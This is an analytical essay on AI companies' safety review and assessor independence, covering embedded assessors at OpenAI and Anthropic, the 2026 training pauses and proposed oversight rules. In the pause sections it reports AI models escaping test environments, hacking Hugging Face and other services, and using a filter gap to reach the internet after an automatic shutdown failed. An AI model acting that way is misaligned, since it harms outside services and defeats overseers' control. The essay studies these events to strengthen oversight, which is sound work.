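Adding more assessors may not help if companies still choose who assesses them. Companies that sell bonds pay agencies to rate how likely the companies are to repay, and a better rating lets them borrow at lower interest rates. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, became a major competitor.

In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied American corporate ratings from 1995 to 2006. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare the two older agencies' ratings under more and less competition. Where Fitch gained more business, the older agencies gave higher ratings. Those ratings also matched bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting defaults. One possible reason is that agencies protect their reputations for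 the sake of future profits, and competition reduces those profits.

The main alternative explanation is that Fitch happened to grow in industries that were already different. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn's result is therefore a reason for suspicion, but much weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial. Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

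Vehicle owners in New York State choose which garage tests their exhaust emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed vehicles at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed. Because there were limits on what garages could charge, leniency was one of the few ways they could attract customers.

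The main alternative explanation here is that garages with many competitors tested cleaner cars or repaired them better before the test. The researchers adjusted for differences between vehicles, but they inferred leniency from the pass rates, whereas Duflo and colleagues had independent readings. Garages lost customers whose cars they failed, which is better evidence that garages were under pressure than that any particular garage cheated.

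These markets only partly resemble AI assessment. A garage earns a fee from every customer, while some of the best-known AI assessors are nonprofits that take no payment from the companies they examine. But they still need access to those companies, because without it they have no internal evidence to publish. An AI company can therefore reward an agreeable assessor by inviting it back.

### How assessors came to work inside AI companies

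Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a model over an internet connection before its release. They could see what the model did, but not how the company trained, monitored or used it. An embedded assessor works inside the company, with access to non-public models or records.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model that staff use.

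*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces embedded assessment to March 2026, when METR placed one employee at Anthropic for three weeks. The employee tested part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

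Inspectors have long worked on site at nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses, but the law gives many of them the right to enter. AI assessors come by invitation. Charnock and colleagues recommend several terms to protect their independence:

- Assessors should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company should explain any refusal.
- Assessment should be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.
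- The company should be able to redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, never a finding because it is unfavourable.
- Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body.

Companies have reasons to be cautious with outside assessors. An assessor who sits among the engineers will come across trade secrets by accident, and a careless one could harm the company or help a rival. Supervising assessors and limiting what they can take off site are sensible responses, but a company can use the same measures to keep assessors away from bad news.

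Amodei pledged in September 2026 that Anthropic would host embedded assessors whatever its competitors did. Altman then promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Ten days later, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessment. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the principles would give companies time to fix problems before assessors published them and let companies request redactions. Time for repairs is reasonable if publishing a weakness would help attackers. But if the company launches the model during that time, the public learns of the problem too late to object to the launch.

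### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its pilot assessors. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, and Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. The table is based on Transluce's announcement and the OpenAI text quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

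| Assessor | What it will examine | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The internal workings of models, which its researchers analyse with Goodfire's own software |
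| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Versions of the model saved during that run, and the run's training, test and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety-case documents |

OpenAI chose all four assessors, and it seems to have favoured competent assessors over compliant ones. METR had already investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Apollo had publicly argued for much deeper access. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, which is the largest and therefore a sensible place to look for problems.

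Of the four, Goodfire has the least independent role. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models, though Goodfire will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire cares about more than money, but it is still awkward for a company to criticise a client that might buy it. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, and the public should treat it more as technical help than as an audit.

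Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Few companies would let outsiders near an unreleased model without such checks, but the power to approve staff could also be used to keep out a known critic. Factories in the Gujarat trial had no equivalent power.

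The payment terms are better than Gujarat's old ones, at least for Transluce. It accepts no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, devices and office space. But Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and the two organisations intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027, on terms they have yet to settle. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement on the broader assessment. A Gujarat auditor hoping for next year's work was in a similar position, though Transluce would lose access rather than a fee.

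A job offer could also influence an assessor. OpenAI's protocols for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, during which a former assessor may not take certain jobs. Charnock and colleagues suggest such periods to protect trade secrets, mainly by keeping assessors from going straight to a rival. A restriction on joining the company they have just assessed would matter more for independence.

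### What the assessors can see and publish

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest of the pilots with a published team size, in which six people work inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is about 100 weeks of work, compared with three for METR's first pilot at Anthropic. But more time can't make up for missing access. Six people given only the records of one training run could study them for four months and learn almost nothing about how staff use the finished model.

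OpenAI also limits assessors' access to its employees. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

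Apollo can't freely publish what it learns, even in an approved conversation. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that the company skipped a safety check on one model. Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule has some merit, since one engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But asking for confirmation reveals to the company what was disclosed, and OpenAI could often guess the source from the short list of approved employees. An engineer who remembers OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak and two colleagues may prefer to say nothing.

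OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information from their reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo's terms don't allow redactions just because a finding is unfavourable, and both Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions. This protection is useful because readers who know that most of the evidence for a reassuring conclusion is missing can give it less weight.

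The tightest restriction on Transluce concerns unreleased models. It will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it can't publish any results about that model. The public could therefore read a favourable report on released models while Transluce's worst finding was about a model still in internal use. This is a large gap, because the Hugging Face attack involved internal models.

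Transluce will send its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce can also appeal disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or go directly to the committee. Direct access to the committee is the strongest part of Transluce's terms, because it lets Transluce report bad news without going through the executives who want the launch. How much this helps depends on whether the committee has time to read the findings and is willing to act on them.

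### Altman's promise and the first phase

Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak has reason to resent the company, but he also knows from his work with METR what outside assessors need. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots, since nobody had forced OpenAI to run them, but concluded that they did not meet Altman's promise. He noticed that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its White House Accord commitments and did not mention Altman's promise.

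OpenAI answers that this is only a first phase. It told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessment and that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time". It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

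Starting gradually is defensible, because a leak during the first pilot could discourage every company from running a second. But that does not explain why Altman promised employee-like access without saying it would come later. The reply would be more convincing with a date for the broader access. Transluce's follow-up, planned for early 2027, will be an early test of it.

In early December, Apollo complained that its access was narrower than it had expected. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Apollo had planned to test four claims:

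- Training had not rewarded models for undermining their developers' controls.
- Demanding tests could not provoke them into doing so.
- They had not tried it while staff were using them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

If Meinke is right, Apollo will have little evidence about the last three. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale also warned that the limits could prevent a definitive finding.

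The full agreement would show who is right about its scope. Apollo's right to discuss its limits publicly has already been useful, because outsiders learned of the problem within weeks instead of having to infer it from gaps in a final report. But going public is difficult for an assessor that has to keep working in OpenAI's offices for months.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic was shorter than Apollo's pilot but covered more kinds of company data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment,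 but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

METR also saw the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, so it could compare what the company believed with what it had told the public. An assessor that had only tested a model could not have made that comparison.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the results. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

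Anthropic's reason is plausible, because the assessment was about what makes AI research faster and a rival could have copied the methods. But a company could give the same reason for removing evidence that merely embarrassed it, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

Anthropic controlled the evidence, but METR still publicly disagreed with part of the August risk report, on a question that affected whether the company had crossed one of its own thresholds. An assessor chosen and hosted by a company can therefore contradict it in public, at least when the assessor takes no fee and has a reputation to protect.

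The missing evidence matters more here because the facts were unclear. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine them. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up had been near 1.3 or 3 instead of about 2. Other experts might have narrowed that range or argued for one end of it if they had seen the data.

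METR had accepted similar limits earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR gave each participating company a private report, and the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose. Assessors may have to accept such terms to get access at all. The terms also leave the public relying on METR's judgment of evidence that nobody else outside the company can check. In Gujarat, by contrast, a second team measured the same chimneys again.

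## What the pauses and delays of 2026 show

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped expensive work over a safety concern at least twice. They would not have done so if launch pressure had completely captured safety review. How much this counts against the capture argument depends on what each company stopped, who decided to stop it and why.

The first pauses followed an attack in July. OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased one, when they got out of the test environment and onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, which they had identified as a possible source of models and data for completing the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). They also hacked four other services, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately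 stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. The table lists the main pauses after that.

| Date (2026) | Company | Activity stopped | Trigger | Length | Who decided | Known effect on a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Work on the Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules | Internal evaluations | Not published | OpenAI named no person or body | Planned delay to Astra, length unknown |
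| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Hugging Face attack and Astra's evaluations | Two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold | OpenAI named no person or body | None on the next model; later ones affected |
| Announced 1 September | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and some hacking tests | Unauthorised actions by its models in July | Several weeks for the training | Not reported | None reported |
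| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A model got past an internet block | 11 days | A person stopped the first run; not reported for the rest | None reported |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | A higher safety standard, with no incident | At least six weeks | Amodei wrote only "we" | No launch date was public |
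| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | Worry about AI speeding up its own development | 14 days per model | Amodei wrote only "we" | Covers research use, not release |

### Training runs and promised products

There is no public evidence that any of these pauses moved an announced launch date. The closest case is OpenAI's Astra model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of "their plans to delay the release" (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). But OpenAI had not published a release date, so outsiders can't calculate the delay.

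Delaying a training run from November to January disappoints fewer customers than delaying a launch, and the company can use the computers for something else in the meantime. A reviewer who gets a training run postponed has therefore probably overcome less resistance than one who stops a launch in the last week before release. OpenAI's 2024 decision to hold back GPT-4o's voice feature was closer to the second case.

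Delaying training can prevent harm that delaying a launch would not. The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test, so a review at launch would have come too late to prevent it.

Anthropic gave up some product work by moving about 150 product engineers to security, starting in April, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Product teams paused new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work, Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The transfers began three months before the July incidents, so the incidents can't have been the original reason for them.

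### Stopping before anything goes wrong

After a company's model hacks somebody and the attack makes the news, the company will almost certainly be blamed for the next one, so reviewers who care only about blame also become more cautious. Even a company with captured reviewers would therefore probably pause for a while.

A pause based on a forecast is better evidence that safety review is working, because the company has to accept a definite loss to avoid a harm that may never happen. OpenAI's pause of 7 August was based on a forecast. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had concluded the night before, based on evaluations over the previous few days and expert assessments, that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused the activities that did not meet its new security requirements, and said that Astra had played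 no part in the Hugging Face attack.

This is how a safety framework is supposed to work, and OpenAI acted within days. But it did so only weeks after the attack, while the public and Congress were paying attention, so nobody can tell whether it would have acted as quickly otherwise.

### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI announced its two-week pause at a bad time for its finances. Its second-quarter revenue had grown 18% from the first quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed because they wanted it to catch up with Anthropic, which had reported more than $11.5 billion in revenue for the same quarter. These figures come from press reports summarised by Liu (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon,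 and that the pause would affect later releases.

The pause may have reduced training less than the monitoring that OpenAI introduced with it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors (the computing power spent on running the models). Some coverage wrongly implied that this was a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. If inference takes up 70% of the computing in a reinforcement-learning run, monitoring adds 14% to the total, and a year of such runs on the same computers produces about six weeks' less training. A company that only wanted to look careful could have paused for two weeks without adding permanent monitoring.

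OpenAI also had practical reasons to pause training. It had just learned that its models could break out of its research systems, and its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A model loose inside OpenAI's network would endanger OpenAI first, so the pause is weak evidence that executives would stop for a danger that fell mainly on outsiders.

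Public and political pressure was strong too. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed the July letter on pacing, and *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, described lawmakers stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although its own post lists the attack first of the two developments that prompted them.

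Liu also relays two more cynical explanations from people online. One is that the pause was marketing. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares, and a reputation for safety might help. But OpenAI's investors were complaining about growth, not recklessness, so a pause seems unlikely to have pleased them. The other explanation is that "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for a training run that was going badly, since outsiders can't tell the difference.

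Publicity explains Anthropic's summer pause even less well, because a company that paused to win praise would have announced it sooner. Anthropic disclosed only on 1 September that it had paused some training for several weeks after its July incidents. In August, it was arguing that it did not need to slow down as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

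### The September halt

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the internet address filter and used it to consult an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026).

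Under the procedure OpenAI had announced a month earlier, staff should pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This run continued for about five times that long. The new monitoring had found the problem quickly, but the company was slow to act.

The decision that followed is good evidence that review was working, because OpenAI had written down in advance what its safety case for the run depended on and stopped when part of it failed. The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the incident had exposed a gap in its network controls. OpenAI therefore stopped the run, and later halted all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models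 until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. It also decided to restart the affected run from the beginning instead of resuming it.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days, counting from the incident. OpenAI decided on the wider halt only afterwards, so most of the work may have stopped for less time.

The order of events also helps separate safety reasons from political ones. OpenAI stopped the first run on the day of the incident, before the public knew about it, so pressure can't easily explain that decision. Pressure may have contributed to the wider halt, which OpenAI announced hours after disclosing other misbehaviour by its agents, some of it involving government data, and while the Senate was investigating the Hugging Face attack. But the wider halt also had a technical reason, since the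 same gap could have affected other runs.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay is the most interesting of these cases because no incident prompted it. Amodei wrote that the company was moving pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company held back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and limited internal use of one model pending more tests. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

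When Anthropic called for a worldwide way to slow AI development in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The November delay is evidence against that suspicion, but only to the extent that it slowed the company.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect, and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reported that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the January run can use better methods than a November run would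 have had. Lifland thought the estimate was slightly too low.

Both statements can be right. The next model may arrive weeks late, which matters to customers, while the date at which AI becomes dangerous hardly changes. The delay could still achieve Anthropic's main aims of protecting the model better against theft and improving its alignment before training starts. But because it slows long-term progress so little, it is only weak evidence of whether the company would accept a delay that slowed progress a lot.

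The 14-day wait could have more effect because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland estimated that continuing the waits as AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is this short because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer inadequate and argued that a company on course for disaster should stop, regardless of what its rivals do.

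Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that this would be an egregious deception and that an employee would expose it. The possibility of exposure offers some protection, but employees would have to know the original schedule and be willing to risk their jobs.

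Politics and publicity probably played a part, since Amodei presented the company's actions as a "demonstration of our belief" in the legislation proposed in the same essay. The actions could still be sincere. Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy relies on other companies copying good practices to attract staff and customers, and they need to know about a delay to copy it.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day it announced the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The week before, they had dipped below their $83 offer price, according to *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One day's trading can't establish why the shares rose. But if investors do reward visible caution, the product side has less to gain from hiding a bad finding than the incentive model assumed.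 Announcing a delay would then also be good publicity, so the price rise supports the cynical reading too.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concluded from Anthropic's wider record that the company sometimes makes real sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't do it, and sometimes does it because it is forced to, in ways that outsiders don't see. That seems to fairly describe how both companies acted in 2026.

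The company involved did not publicly credit a review body with demanding the pause in any of these cases. The pauses show that executives will stop work when they are worried, but not whether reviewers can stop it when executives are not. Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's board committee twice requested delays is better evidence on that point, though it gives less detail about which work stopped.

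### When speed is a safety judgement

A quick release is not necessarily a sign of capture either. OpenAI argues that models with strong hacking skills should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that society will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents, but that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

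Suppose, with invented numbers, that launching a new model today carries a 3% chance of enabling a serious attack, and that another month of testing would cut this to 1%. Attackers using rival models have a 4% chance of causing such an attack during that month, or 1% if defenders have the new model. The total risk is about 4% if the company launches now and about 5% if it waits, so a reviewer who cares only about safety should approve the launch. If the new model lowered the attackers' chance only to 3%, the total risk of launching now would be about 6%, and the reviewer should wait.

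The company could also give the model only to trusted defenders for the month, which would bring the total to about 2% if none of them leaked it. OpenAI and Anthropic already release some models to selected partners first. The defensive argument is therefore often a good reason for early access but a weaker one for an early public launch.

Another argument for speed is that a careful company should stay ahead of careless ones. A second commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might see an 80% chance of a good outcome if it leads and 60% if somebody else does. If a pause cut Anthropic's chance of leading from 50% to 40% without making its own AI safer, the overall chance of a good outcome would fall from 70% to 68%. The pause would be worthwhile only if it raised the 80% to more than 85%. Someone who sincerely believes this argument should still accept some pauses and be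 able to say roughly how much extra safety would justify one.

Certain internal records would help to separate such a judgement from capture:

- **The written case for speed and the launch schedule, both with dates.** A safety argument that first appears after managers have promised a launch is more likely to be an excuse.
- **The reviewers' recommendation, with earlier drafts.** If they wanted to wait and the final text calls speed the safer choice, someone should be able to point to the evidence that changed it.
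- **The same calculation for other models.** A company that finds speed safer even for a product with no defensive use is probably starting from the answer.
- **The original training schedule and a log of what the computers did during a pause.** These would show whether Anthropic delayed its run or merely announced its normal timetable.
- **The name of whoever first asked for a pause, and the date.** A request from a tester before an incident supports the working-review explanation much better than one from a communications team after it.
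- **The conditions for resuming, and the test results when work resumed.** OpenAI published its conditions in September while the halt was still in force, so it could do the same for later pauses and add the results.

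## Rules and designs meant to keep safety review independent

The pauses of 2026 did not show that reviewers can stop a launch executives want. Researchers, lawmakers and some executives have proposed rules that would give reviewers more authority, time or job security, change who picks outside assessors, or make rival companies delay launches together.

### Auditors for the board and required sign-off

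Directors of an AI company work part-time and get most of their information from executives. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes giving them a second source, an internal audit team that reports to the board rather than the chief executive. When the head of safety tells the board how dangerous a model is, the head of audit would advise it on how far to trust that assessment.

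Internal auditors could check which dangerous abilities the testers never looked for. They could sit in on meetings where staff interpret test results, and find out whether the company follows its safety framework or only completes the paperwork. Employees could also complain to them confidentially. Schuett wrote that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit team, and seven of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored in 2025 still contained nothing on internal audit.

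Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results. But well-run companies may be more willing to pay for good auditors, so it is hard to know how much the auditors contribute.

Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors. An auditor may hope for a job in management, for example, or depend on an executive for next year's budget. The board can weaken this influence by setting the audit team's budget and keeping the power to dismiss the team's head. The auditors also need the right to call a board committee meeting at short notice, because if they find a flaw in the tests a week before launch, a report for the next quarterly meeting will come too late.

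A required sign-off can stop a launch because the company cannot release the model until a named person or committee approves it, whereas an audit only gives directors information.

A busy committee could approve everything to avoid delaying launches, and a company could replace an approver who refuses too often. A sign-off rule therefore has to specify who appoints and removes the approver. It should also require the approver to record the evidence behind each decision, so that someone can later check whether the approver read it.

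Both designs take time. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws that added weeks or months. Schuett argues that such delays can be in a company's interest, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That is a good argument for catching embarrassing errors, but a weaker one for catching dangers that would mainly harm people outside the company.

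### Minimum review periods

A minimum review period guarantees testers some time even if the engineers finish late. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for any significantly more capable model, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. The rule covers research use, so it would not by itself delay a public launch.

The earlier formula for finding a hidden ability gives a rough estimate of how much the wait would help. If testers need eight weeks on average to find a particular ability, they have a 66% chance of finding it within 60 days and an 80% chance within 90, compared with 22% within the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily.

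annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out a similar rule in more detail. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. For a set number of days afterwards, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Because of the fingerprint, a company couldn't test one version and then quietly use another.

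Engineers could keep training the model during the wait. annawang thinks banning this would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing. An auditor could also release one named version early for a specific emergency, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the exception. If companies routinely got such exceptions, the minimum wait would no longer exist.

Companies might also try to escape the rule by improving their models in small steps. Suppose the rule requires a wait for any model that scores at least 10 points higher on some index, and a company makes five improvements of nine points each. If the rule compared each version with the one just before it, no version would have to wait, although the last would score 45 points higher than the original. annawang's rule compares each version with the last one that completed a wait, so the second improvement, which brings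 the total gain to 18 points, would trigger a new wait.

American law already requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and, usually, to wait 30 days so that officials can object before the deal closes. A 2001 change in the law exempted many smaller deals. Economist Thomas Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) found that investigations of the newly exempt deals almost stopped, and that more of these deals were between direct competitors. This suggests that a waiting rule can change what companies do, and that they have good reason to lobby over its threshold.

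The wait would do less to slow AI overall. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. They conclude that the proposal would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei had written could greatly reduce the risk. I think the better argument for the wait is that testers could use the time, provided the company is also required to run the tests.

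### Protection for employees who report danger

Time and authority don't help reviewers who are afraid to use them. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has protected employees of frontier developers against retaliation if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate.

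The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and tell their directors about the reports every quarter.

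These protections have several gaps:

- An engineer without safety duties who notices a skipped test is not a covered employee, and neither is an outside contractor.
- The act does not list journalists or outside assessors among the people to whom an employee may report. Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR, which OpenAI reportedly gave as the reason for his dismissal, would probably fall outside it.
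- A tester may know that one week was too short without knowing of any specific danger. Unless the company also broke its published framework, the act may not protect that complaint.

Other laws may fill some of the gaps. A general California law protects employees who report lawbreaking to the government. Since August 2026, European whistleblower rules, which also protect contractors, have covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. New York's RAISE Act, which otherwise resembles SB 53, has no whistleblower protections, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026).

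Even a protected reporting channel can fail in a small team. If only six people knew about a test result, an anonymous report about it is barely anonymous. Schuett's auditors could help hide the source by investigating the report as part of a wider review.

### What Congress changed at Boeing

American aviation law protects safety reviewers more strongly than SB 53 does. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Boeing still employs the people who review its designs for the government, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must now approve each new reviewer. The law also made it an offence for a manufacturer's staff to interfere with the reviewers' work, and extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees.

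Congress also ordered an outside review. The expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of these representatives, which left fewer opportunities to interfere with or punish them. But the company could still retaliate through their salaries and layoff ranking. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the workforce over safety culture.

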